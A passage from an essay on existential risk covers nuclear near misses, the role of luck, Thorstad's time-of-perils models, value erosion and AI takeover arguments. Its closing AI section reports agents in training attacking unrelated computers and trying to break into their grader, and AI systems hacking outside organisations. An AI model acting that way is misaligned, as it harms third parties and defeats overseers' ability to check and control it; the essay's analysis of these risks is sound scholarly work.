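The Cuban Missile Crisis was dangerous even without the incident on the Soviet submarine B-59. Ord describes how Kennedy had agreed to attack Cuba if anyone shot down an American U-2 spy plane, but changed his mind when a Soviet general had one shot down against Khrushchev's orders. The Americans didn't know that the Soviet forces in Cuba had more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. Kennedy later put the chance that the crisis would have ended in nuclear war at between one in three and even, and Paul Nitze, who advised his war council, put it at 10 per cent. Ord estimates 10 to 50 per cent.

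### A false alarm in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that an American missile was on its way, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, decided it was a false alarm. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

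Relations were very tense because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner that month, killing 269 people. But Petrov's job was to pass warnings on, not to launch missiles, and his superiors might also have waited for radar to confirm the attack. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), the physicist Max Tegmark says that without Petrov and Arkhipov, a global nuclear war might already have happened. That may be true, but it depends on what several other people would have done next.

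### Pelopidas on luck

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas thinks that scholars and governments have not taken luck seriously enough as an explanation for the absence of nuclear war. He uses "luck" for cases in which something other than people's precautions prevented disaster, which distinguishes it from successful risk management. According to CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, a European Union summary of his research, his team looked for past incidents in which factors beyond human control, such as technical failures and breaches of protocol, had averted a catastrophe.

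The blocked stairway on B-59 fits this description. If Ketov was right, it delayed a panicking captain long enough to affect the outcome, but the man with signalling equipment who blocked it had not been put there as a safeguard. The navy would therefore be wrong to conclude from the incident that its launch procedures worked.

Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that this kind of mistake makes people dangerously overconfident. If governments credit their methods for every crisis that ends peacefully, each narrow escape will make them more willing to risk another. He also disputes the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. His main case is France, where he finds some of the sources of overconfidence especially acute.

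In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, Pelopidas (2020) extends the criticism to his own profession, arguing that scholarship on nuclear weapons has a survivability bias. Researchers study a world in which nuclear war didn't happen, and can easily come to think of that as the normal result.

His argument doesn't show that humanity avoided nuclear disaster mostly by luck. A near miss shows that luck was decisive only if disaster was likely without the lucky accident.

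### The case for deterrence

The usual explanation for the peace is deterrence. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, summarises this as the idea that nuclear war is always possible but very unlikely, because everyone expects it to be terrible. A taboo against using nuclear weapons has strengthened this caution.

Some scholars think the near misses came less close to nuclear war than they sound. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, argues that no incident since the Second World War has come close to nuclear war. The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, writes that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962, despite many crises and even wars involving nuclear states.

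The Cuban crisis gives this view some support. Kennedy called off his planned attack and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles because both feared what would follow. But Ord adds that Khrushchev hurried to announce the withdrawal because he couldn't stop forces in Cuba from shooting down another plane. And the tactical weapons couldn't deter the Americans from invading, because the Americans didn't know they were there. Deterrence may explain why neither leader wanted war, but not wanting war wasn't enough to make them safe.

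The political scientist Sharon Weiner (2023) describes a common belief that deterrence "fails safe", meaning that when something goes wrong, calm judgment prevails and the technical safeguards hold. She takes from Pelopidas the alternative view that near misses ended well by coincidence. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House report on near misses, concludes that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol.

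*How close is humanity to destroying itself?* (Chivers, 2020) retells one such story from Ord's book. During the Cuban crisis, an American captain on Okinawa received an order to launch nuclear missiles. He refused because the alert level was below the one for war, and he sent two men to shoot the officer at another launch centre if that officer tried to launch without confirmation. Other veterans of the unit have denied that this happened. If it did, the captain broke the rules to do what the people who wrote them presumably wanted.

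### Whose control?

A decision doesn't show that humanity controls its future just because a person made it. A defender of human control could cite Arkhipov's refusal, since he wanted to prevent a launch and succeeded. But Savitsky's order was also a human choice, and hardly anyone would have called it control if it had started a nuclear war.

If almost any Soviet officer in Arkhipov's place would have calmed the captain down, much of the credit belongs to the navy's selection and training, which people had set up deliberately. But if only Arkhipov would have done it, the result depended on which submarine he happened to sail in. Ord's version suggests luck, because on the other three submarines the captain and the political officer could have fired without anyone else's consent. Ketov's version is more reassuring, since another officer on the tower could probably have recognised the signals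 too. Petrov thought that a colleague on duty in his place would have raised the alarm, because his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey.

Rules can make good outcomes depend less on particular people. Suppose that one officer in ten would agree to launch in a situation like B-59's. If one officer decides, the chance that ten such incidents all end well is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If three officers must all agree and they decide independently, the chance of a launch falls to one in 1,000 per incident, and the chance that all ten end well rises to 99 per cent. That would be real control, because people would have designed the system to prevent a launch even when some officers panicked. However, three officers in the same submarine hear the same explosions and breathe the same bad air, so their decisions are far from independent.

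B-59's survival is some evidence that navies can control their weapons if it resulted from a rule that required several officers to agree. If it depended on Arkhipov's temperament instead, one man had control for a few minutes, and humanity was lucky that he was there.

### What 81 years of peace can show

The length of the peace may show that the risk was low, whatever happened in particular incidents. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* every year, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

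| Chance of war each year | No war in 81 years | At least one war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 99.4% |

The record is good evidence against a risk of 5 per cent a year, but it is compatible with both 0.1 per cent and 2 per cent. Someone who initially thought 0.1, 1 and 2 per cent were equally likely should now give them probabilities of about 59, 28 and 12 per cent respectively. This is more optimistic than the initial view, but it still implies about a one in three chance of nuclear war in the next century if the yearly risk stays the same.

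The risk of nuclear war surely wasn't the same every year. Until 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and a few days in 1962 may have been more dangerous than whole decades since. Suppose the Cuban crisis had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war, and each of the other 80 years had a 0.5 per cent chance. The chance of avoiding nuclear war throughout would then be about 45 per cent, so the fact that none has happened is compatible with even a very dangerous crisis.

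*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), by Nassim Taleb, gives another reason to be careful with records of war. A few extreme events can account for most of the deaths, so a single new one can overturn conclusions drawn from the record. Several decades without an extreme war are therefore weak evidence that one can't happen.

A low risk of nuclear war does not show that people are in control. An island may be safe from earthquakes because of its geology. To credit people with the absence of nuclear war, one would have to show that their precautions lowered the risk.

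### What survivors can observe

Another problem with counting peaceful years is that nobody would be here to count them if a war had killed everyone. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) note in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that observers can only find that their own species has survived so far.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković gives a simple model of this in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Let *P* be the chance of a catastrophe during some period, and *Q* the chance that humans survive it. Someone who is alive afterwards will find a catastrophe in the record with probability

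*PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the probability of a war within 81 years, *P*, is about 56 per cent. If the chance of humanity surviving such a war, *Q*, is 10 per cent, survivors will find a war in their past only 11 per cent of the time. Anyone who took 11 per cent as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of five. Ćirković calls this factor anthropic overconfidence. The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, because survivors would see a peaceful record however high the risk had been.

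For nuclear war, *Q* is probably much closer to 1. Chivers reports that Ord thinks a nuclear war would be unlikely to kill everyone. If *Q* is 95 per cent and the yearly risk is 1 per cent, survivors will find a peaceful record 46 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 44 per cent expected otherwise. The effect could be larger if the number of survivors also matters, but philosophers disagree about whether it does.

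They also disagree about whether to make the correction at all. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. He would not be alive to wonder why if they had hit him, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, a woman born in 1935 could have worked out in 1945 how likely she was to live through the next 81 years at each level of risk, so she can treat her survival as ordinary evidence of how high the risk was. The case is harder for people born later, who might never have existed if there had been a war. Some philosophers treat their own existence as further evidence that the risk was low, which exactly cancels Ćirković's correction.

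Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem when estimating the risk of cosmic disasters. If such disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed quite late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that these disasters are rare. But the method works only for dangers unrelated to human activity, so it can't be used for nuclear war.

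Near misses are more useful because survivors can study them. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist, argues that a fuller list would help put a lower bound on nuclear risk, since governments keep some cases secret. The post *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* suggests that secrecy is a limited problem because governments generally release documents after 25 years. A reader replied that this is an American rule and that other nuclear states are less open. The public learned about B-59 about 35 years after the incident, and this depended on retired officers being willing to talk.

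### Nuclear danger in 2025 and 2026

The past may also be a poor guide to present risk. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock four seconds closer to midnight, partly because three conflicts in 2025 carried a risk of nuclear escalation (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). The clock reflects expert judgement, which nobody can check against a known probability.

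The political scientist Rose McDermott (2026) argues that many leaders of newer nuclear powers run personal regimes in which institutions and public opinion do little to restrain them, so their own psychology matters more. She discusses four biases, including overconfidence and the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to expect plans to go more smoothly than they do. She also expects artificial intelligence and hypersonic missiles to make misperception more likely. If she is right, peace now depends more on who is in charge, whereas reliable control would require it to depend less on individual leaders.

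Other recent work finds evidence that nuclear risks have been managed successfully. Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, counts the fact that Russia has not used nuclear weapons in Ukraine as a success of the Western response, "at least for now". According to NSD's newsletter article *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*, George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment graded every Russian nuclear threat of the war and found only one urgent, in September and October 2022. American officials privately warned Moscow at the time, and in November the Russian army withdrew from Kherson before Ukrainian forces could trap it.

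The warnings may have worked, but the retreat also removed one likely reason for using a nuclear weapon, and Vladimir Putin may never have intended to use one. Without better evidence from Moscow, it is hard to know how much the warnings mattered.

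## How assumptions about control enter existential risk analysis

Ord argues that a new period of history began with the first atomic explosion in 1945, when people gained the power to destroy themselves without the wisdom to make sure they won't. In a 2019 talk, he called this period the precipice and said it can't last more than a few centuries, because humanity will either take control of its destiny and bring the risk down to a sustainable level or destroy itself.

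Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at about one in six. If that risk never changed, humanity would have a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries and a 3 per cent chance of surviving twenty. So if Ord is roughly right and civilisation is still flourishing in the year 4000, the risk has almost certainly fallen. But this is no reason to expect it to fall. Similarly, someone still alive years after taking up Russian roulette has almost certainly stopped playing, but that doesn't make a new player likely to stop in time.

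The risk might also fall without anyone taking control. Defences against engineered diseases could prove cheap, or technology could stop advancing before the worst weapons become easy to build. Ord's two alternatives leave out this kind of luck. He is confident that people can reduce the risk deliberately, and says that humanity's future is "almost entirely within humanity's control". He thinks it is difficult to get people to look far enough ahead and past their present conflicts. That difficulty has so far prevented nuclear disarmament.

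### What it is worth to survive a century

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that a higher risk of catastrophe often does not make it more important to reduce that risk, although it seems obvious that it would. He starts with a simple model from Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of catastrophe, *r*. Every catastrophe in the model is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

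Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives that century. It survives this one with probability 1 − *r*, this one and the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The future is worth only five centuries if the risk per century is one in six, but 999 centuries if it is one in 1,000.

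Now suppose that people can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, but can't change the risk in later centuries.

1. The risk this century falls from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, so the chance of surviving it rises by *fr*.
2. If humanity survives, it gets the value of this century, *v*, and a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*.
3. The gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The value of a proportional cut in this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving the risk is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1, and even removing it completely is worth only one century. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter.

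One century of human life is still worth a great deal, but the model doesn't support the claim by Bostrom and others that tiny reductions in existential risk are worth more than almost anything else people could do. Thorstad points out that cutting the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, and that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions:

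- Later centuries might be worth more, with the second worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth 50 centuries like ours if the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only half a century if it is 20 per cent.
- People might cut the risk by 10 per cent in every future century at once. If the risk was 20 per cent, this would still be worth only five-ninths of a century.

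Reducing the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher, which weakens the pessimist's case for reducing it. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only half a year when it is 20 per cent.

### If the danger passes

Thorstad thinks pessimists can best escape this result by assuming that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. This assumption is known as the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

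In the simplest version, the risk is *r* this century and *s* in every later century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* still raises the chance of survival by *fr*, but the survivors now get *v*/*s* instead of *v*/*r*. The gain is

*f* × *r* × *v*/*s*

If *r* is one in six, *s* is one in 10,000, and people remove this century's risk entirely, the gain is 10,000/6, or about 1,667 centuries. If the risk instead stayed at one in six in later centuries, the gain would be one century. The danger this century and the effort to remove it are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about later centuries.

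| Risk in each later century | Value of removing a one-in-six risk this century |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 1 century |
| 1 in 100 | 17 centuries |
| 31 in 10,000 | 54 centuries |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,667 centuries |

Ord estimates the risk from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at one in 10,000. If the total risk fell to that level, almost none of it could come from war, engineered diseases or dangerous machines. Ord thinks existing human-made risks are about 30 times as large as the natural ones. If only the risks from emerging technology disappeared, the total would be about 31 in 10,000, and the gain would be 54 centuries.

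The risk would also have to stay low. Suppose that whatever keeps it low has a 1 per cent chance of failing permanently in each later century, after which the risk returns to one in six. The gain then falls from 1,667 centuries to about 17. Yet even that arrangement would last 10,000 years on average, longer than any government has lasted.

Ord hopes that existential risk could fall by a small percentage each century instead of staying constant at a low level. If it started at 0.1 per cent per century and each century's risk were 99 per cent of the previous century's, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of never suffering a catastrophe, whereas a constant 0.1 per cent risk would eventually lead to one. But safeguards would have to keep improving for tens of thousands of years.

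The value of reducing risk also depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. Thorstad considers a risk of 20 per cent a century that eventually falls to one in 10,000. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries if the danger lasts for two centuries, 27 if it lasts for ten, and only a tenth of a century if it lasts for fifty. He compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. It makes sense for them to spend a lot on getting through the danger if it will be over after the weekend, but if it will last all year, they are almost sure to die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

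However, a person can place a high value on removing this century's risk without being sure that the danger will pass. Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance to the 1,667-century case and 90 per cent to constant risk should value removing this century's risk at about 168 centuries. To bring that value close to one century, a critic would have to show that the time of perils is very unlikely, not merely unproven. A critic could instead reject the method, perhaps because it lets a small chance of an enormous benefit outweigh everything else.

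### Why the risk might fall

Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord treats humanity as a collective agent in its infancy, which could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity even if individual people stayed much the same. Thorstad replies that neither says much about why humanity would become wiser or how greater wisdom would reduce existential risk so sharply.

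Thorstad tests what difference uniting humanity would make. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people merged with all the others, its government would represent 20 times as many people, so existential risk would become at most 20 times more important to that government. For India and China, which each have over 15 per cent, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Thorstad considers even a factor of 20 far too little.

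But a limited change in what governments care about can have a much larger effect on what they do. In the fishery example, a single owner of all ten boats would count ten times as much of the damage as each crew does, which would be enough to keep every boat in port. Thorstad's limit of 20 therefore applies to how much governments would care about the risk, not to how far the risk could fall. This still doesn't show that the risk would fall to one in 10,000, because a united humanity could make a fatal mistake, and humanity isn't yet the kind of agent that could have virtues.

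Similarly, Thorstad doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are. Voters accept some patient institutions, such as independent central banks, but these require smaller sacrifices than Thorstad thinks existential safety would. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, draws on Hannah Arendt to argue that people will always be a danger to one another and that only durable public institutions can limit that danger. Ord also wants such institutions, but if Arendt is right, nobody should expect them to end the danger permanently.

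In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner offered an economic reason why existential risk might eventually fall. In his model, the risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, and they value survival more because they have more to lose. A sensible society therefore moves more and more of its workers and scientists into safety. The risk may rise for several centuries before falling towards zero.

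Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but has three main objections:

- Most pessimists fear new technology more than consumption, and technology doesn't fit into the model in the same way.
- Safety research can itself be dangerous. A system that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.
- The model assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way. In practice every country would like the others to pay for safety, because it would be safer even if it paid nothing itself.

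A participant in the discussion of Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* adds that Aschenbrenner's result depends mainly on safety research reducing risk quickly enough. The assumption about resources seems more serious here. The result describes what would happen if humanity acted like one sensible person, so it can't be a reason to think that humanity will act that way.

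Some people hope that settling other planets would protect humanity from extinction. If each of five planets independently had a one in six chance of losing its population in a given century, the chance of losing all five populations would be only one in 7,776. But this calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If there was also a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would kill everyone on every planet, the total risk would stay above 1 per cent however many planets people settled.

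Thorstad argues that the largest dangers on Ord's list could spread in this way. He finds it hard to believe that a machine that had taken over the Earth would be defeated by "a few stubborn Martian colonists", or that people who built a pathogen to kill everyone couldn't get it to Mars. Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning, but there probably won't be any for many millennia. Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, criticises Thorstad's argument, though he too suspects that humanity won't survive in the long run without some development that greatly changes its prospects. Settlement could also matter even if it comes late, since on Thorstad's own figures reducing the risk now is worth a good deal if safety is ten centuries away, though very little if it is fifty.

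Thorstad sets aside advanced artificial intelligence as too large a question for his paper. Assadi explains in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* why AI might help keep risk low. An AI system able to do almost all human work could also make important decisions and enforce rules. It wouldn't age, it could store its goals in many error-checked copies, and its owners might be able to reset it if the goals drifted. This would address the problem of safeguards breaking down after a few thousand years. But the best reason to expect low risk later is then closely tied to AI, which Ord considers the largest single source of risk this century. Even if AI did keep risk low, people might no longer be in control.

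### Events and weak structures

Ord's one in six combines separate estimates for dangers such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. This way of counting encourages people to ask who might cause each disaster and how to stop them. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, think it is too narrow. They borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

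A hazard is an outside danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. A major earthquake, for example, is a risk only if buildings or institutions in the earthquake zone can't withstand it.

On this view, people can sometimes control an outcome without controlling its cause. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance this century of an eruption that ruins harvests around the world, and a 10 per cent chance that civilisation would never recover from it. The risk of permanent collapse from an eruption is then one in 1,000. Nobody can stop the eruption, but if people learned to produce enough food without sunlight, the chance of never recovering might fall to 1 per cent, and the risk to one in 10,000.

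Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how people came to have them:

- Some are part of being human. People need regular food and water, which makes them easier to wipe out than tardigrades, tiny animals that can go without either for years.
- Some come from a failure to act, such as not building a defence against asteroids.
- Some are side effects of what people do. Global markets favour the same few staple crops everywhere, so one engineered plant disease could do enormous damage.
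- Some are deliberate. A country may plan to launch its nuclear missiles as soon as it detects an attack, which strengthens deterrence but makes an accidental war more likely.

Nobody intended to make the world's food supply fragile, so there is no culprit to stop. Liu and colleagues suggest that civilisation could end through slow decline and several moderate shocks, and note that even small shocks have destabilised vulnerable societies. They also worry that an easy technical fix for one danger could give governments an excuse not to address the underlying weaknesses.

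This correction is useful but difficult to apply, because nearly any social problem can count as a vulnerability and Liu and colleagues don't estimate how much each one adds to the chance of extinction. Past collapses were also regional, and people elsewhere carried on. The approach has nevertheless spread. According to *What could go wrong?*, a 2023 United Nations report on dangers that could escalate into global catastrophes defined those dangers in combination with vulnerabilities and exposures.

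If fragile structures account for much of the risk, the claim that humanity is in a temporary "time of perils" becomes harder to defend. People might defeat engineered diseases and then face a new danger with the same concentrated food supply and the same distrust of governments. But strengthening those structures would help against many dangers at once, including some nobody has thought of.

### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

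Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp agree that researchers pay too much attention to hazards. They blame the field's founding assumptions, which they call the "techno-utopian approach" in *Democratising Risk* (2024). This approach combines three beliefs: that enhanced successors to humans could have far better lives than ours, that the best future is the one with the most total well-being, and that the effects of our choices on the very distant future can matter more than anything else.

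These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose humans lived fairly and sustainably on Earth for another billion years, without much further technological progress. In Thorstad's simple model, that future would be worth ten million centuries. Cremer and Kemp point out that it would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because humanity would never reach the technological maturity that he regards as its potential. They suspect that most people would disagree with him, and argue that a small, wealthy and unrepresentative group shouldn't decide this for everyone.

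Ord's definition is more neutral because it leaves open what humanity's potential is. He wants people to reach safety first and then hold a "long reflection" on what sort of future they want. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't tell whether humanity's potential is safe until they have some idea of what it is. They also ask whom Ord means by "we" when he writes about steering humanity to safety. Ord could answer that nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, whatever else they want. Cremer and Kemp mostly accept that, so their objection applies mainly to stagnation, collapse and other outcomes that leave people alive.

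Cremer and Kemp's most relevant criticism here is that the field treats dangerous technologies as more or less inevitable and concentrates on developing the safer ones first. In their reading, *The Precipice* recommends research on making AI safe but doesn't recommend delaying or stopping AI, even though Ord considers it the greatest danger. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that humanity's future is almost entirely within its control. Cremer and Kemp note that if people can't refuse a technology that might kill them, the world is already locked into its course.

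Cremer and Kemp cite weather modification as evidence that refusal is possible. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty banned the military use of such techniques and seems to have curtailed research on them. But changing the weather was never a very reliable weapon, so states lost little by giving it up. They acknowledge Dafoe's more careful view that military and economic competition makes some technologies very hard to refuse, and their example is weak evidence against it.

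They also argue that studying existential risk can be dangerous, since governments can use fear of extinction to justify emergency powers. The threat of nuclear war, for example, helped give the American president sole authority to launch a nuclear attack. They cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters when governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. If safety depends on some group taking control, that group's actions have to count as one of the risks.

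### Value erosion

Competition could ruin the future without killing anyone. Companies and countries in a race often have an incentive to cut corners on safety. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, extends this to anything people value that puts them at a disadvantage, such as privacy or equality. If competition goes on long enough with nobody governing it, what competes best may shape the future instead of what is good, a process Dafoe calls value erosion.

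Competition can also cause ordinary catastrophes. Dafoe describes a standard model in which two rivals keep raising the level of danger until one gives up. In this model, a leader who values winning as much as avoiding a nuclear war would rationally accept up to about a one in three chance of that war. Real leaders could take greater risks because of overconfidence or pride. If much of the risk comes from this kind of rivalry, it is unlikely to stay low while the rivalry continues.

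One objection to the idea that competition erodes human values is that people have become richer, healthier and freer during two centuries of intense competition. Dafoe replies that farming brought no clear improvement of this kind. The Industrial Revolution may have been different because machines made human workers more productive, so states with educated and free citizens became stronger. If AI replaces workers instead of helping them, and governments depend less on their citizens' support, competition could stop rewarding states for treating people well. This reply makes the past two centuries weaker evidence about the future, but it doesn't show that things will get worse.

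Because value erosion is slow, people might have time to notice it and agree on a response. Dafoe adds that it might also be too slow to alarm anyone. He ends with a choice much like Ord's, suggesting that humanity can't flourish in the long run if technology keeps getting more powerful and great powers keep competing.

### A catastrophe, or only different

Assadi says that an evolutionary future would count as value erosion only if it fell dramatically short of what was possible, though it wouldn't have to be worse than nothing. Competition helped to produce many of the good things in the world today. But being good and being good at competing are different properties, so it would be surprising if competition reliably led to the best outcomes.

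If competition led to Bostrom's world of productive machines with nobody conscious in it, almost everyone would call that a catastrophe. It is harder to judge a future in which our descendants have merged their minds, abandoned romantic love and are extremely happy. Most people alive now wouldn't choose this, but it isn't clear that their disapproval makes it a disaster, since Stone Age foragers might have been just as appalled by modern office life.

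Assadi compares futures with the best possible one, which could contain so many people, living so well, that it might be thousands of times better than a merely good one. By this standard, an evolutionary future could be pleasant and still fall drastically short, and so could a future that people chose. If everyone on Earth voted to stay here and live comfortably, they would control their future and might still suffer an existential catastrophe. So it seems better to judge a future by what it contains, and to treat the question of who chose it separately.

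The answer affects what people should work on. In Thorstad's model, value erosion would lower *v*, the value of each century, and leave the risk of extinction unchanged. If competition were going to reduce every later century to a tenth of its potential value, removing a one in six risk of extinction this century would increase the expected value of those later centuries by a fifth. Raising them to two-tenths of their potential value would double that expected value. If both were equally easy, improving later centuries would matter much more than making survival more likely.

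They probably aren't equally easy. Assadi measures how tractable value erosion is by comparing its probability if nobody does anything with its probability if people make their best realistic effort. Someone who thinks competition is almost unstoppable might put these at 80 and 79 per cent, while someone who thinks people have more choice might put them at 20 and 15 per cent. The first person sees a much higher risk, but expects the effort to reduce it by one percentage point rather than five.

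In a later interview, Dafoe says that history isn't just the sum of everyone's efforts, because the system can sometimes fully offset them. For similar reasons, Assadi suspects that value erosion is harder to prevent than more sudden dangers. Reducing the risk of value erosion by even one percentage point could still be worth a lot if the future is long enough, which depends on how far the risk of extinction falls.

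## Artificial intelligence and the idea of losing control

Ord considers AI the largest single source of existential risk this century, and warnings about it have become more urgent. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes this warning but calls the prediction of an overthrow that soon an outlier. Most people who fear an AI takeover think such extreme risks are a few years away, and critics dispute many of their premises.

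People often describe the danger as humanity losing control of its future. But nobody can lose control they never had, and humanity's control over the long run seems patchy at best. AI could take away at least three different things:

- Control that people already have. Governments phased out CFCs, for example, and they can still order a company to shut down a data centre.
- The chance of gaining more control later, by learning to foresee problems and keep agreements.
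- Influence that people have because institutions need their work and consent. Employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, so people affect the future even when they aren't trying to.

Someone who thinks humanity has never been in charge can still worry that AI might take away its chance to gain control in the future, just as a child who has never controlled any money can lose an inheritance.

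A machine takeover would probably end all three at once, but AI could also take away one without the others. A government with obedient AI systems might have more control than any government today and yet no longer need its citizens.

### The gorilla argument

Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), both compare humanity's possible future to the position of gorillas today. The argument goes roughly like this:

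1. Gorillas are stronger than humans, but their survival now depends more on what humans do than on what gorillas do.
2. This is because humans are more intelligent.
3. People may build machines that are much more intelligent than humans.
4. Human survival would then depend more on what the machines do than on what humans do.

On this argument, intelligence sets humans apart and gives them power, but they will not keep the advantage. The argument doesn't depend on humanity controlling its future. Gorillas never controlled theirs. Before humans spread, the gorillas' future depended on things like disease and the climate, and then it came to depend on a species with purposes of its own.

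If Henrich is right that humans owe their dominance mainly to cumulative culture, the second step is too simple. One clever human alone in a forest poses little threat to gorillas. Similarly, one machine that could outthink any single person might be unable to overpower a civilisation that has accumulated techniques over thousands of years.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because developers train AI systems on much of what people have written. The systems therefore start with much of human culture, whereas the explorers who starved in Panama lacked local knowledge. Copies of an AI system can also share what they learn much faster than people can, and in Henrich's theory, large, well-connected populations build up skills fastest.

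AI agents already work in groups. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, into a group of OpenAI's agents. During training in the summer of 2026, the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves so the group could succeed, and tried to break into the program grading them.

Written culture leaves out a lot of practical skill, though, and machines still need people to build power stations and repair chip factories. This dependence gives people some leverage, which gorillas never had over humans, but it would shrink as robots improved.

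Another difference is that gorillas didn't design humans, whereas people design AI systems and can try to choose their goals. So far they have only partly succeeded. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents from 2026. In July, OpenAI admitted that its AI had hacked the start-up Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its AI, Claude, had hacked three organisations. Breaches this rare are compatible with developers controlling their systems most of the time, but a single breach by a much more capable system might be enough for people to lose control of it.

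A species that depends on a more powerful one doesn't necessarily go extinct. Mountain gorillas increased from roughly 600 in the 1980s to more than 1,000 today, largely because people protected them. But the gorillas had no say in this, and people could have decided otherwise.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI system ever rebelled. Their argument has six steps:

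1. Economies, cultures and states shape the future, and they mostly produce results that people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly just by being needed.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
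5. The systems affect each other. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying for laws that help it replace more.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves. If this were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay workers. Most people can buy things because somebody will pay for their work. If AI did that work more cheaply, firms that insisted on human workers would lose business to firms that didn't. A firm can also copy an AI system almost at once, while a human expert takes years to train. As people came to expect automation, they would have less reason to learn the skills it threatened, which would make automation happen faster.

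People might not notice from their pay that they are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise, then collapse before automation is complete. Even if wages never fell, workers could lose influence. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays 60 of them in wages. AI then makes the economy twenty times larger, while the workers' share falls from 60 to 5 per cent. Wages now come to 100 units, so workers are two-thirds richer, but businesses have much less reason to care what they want because they receive a much smaller share of all income.

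Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

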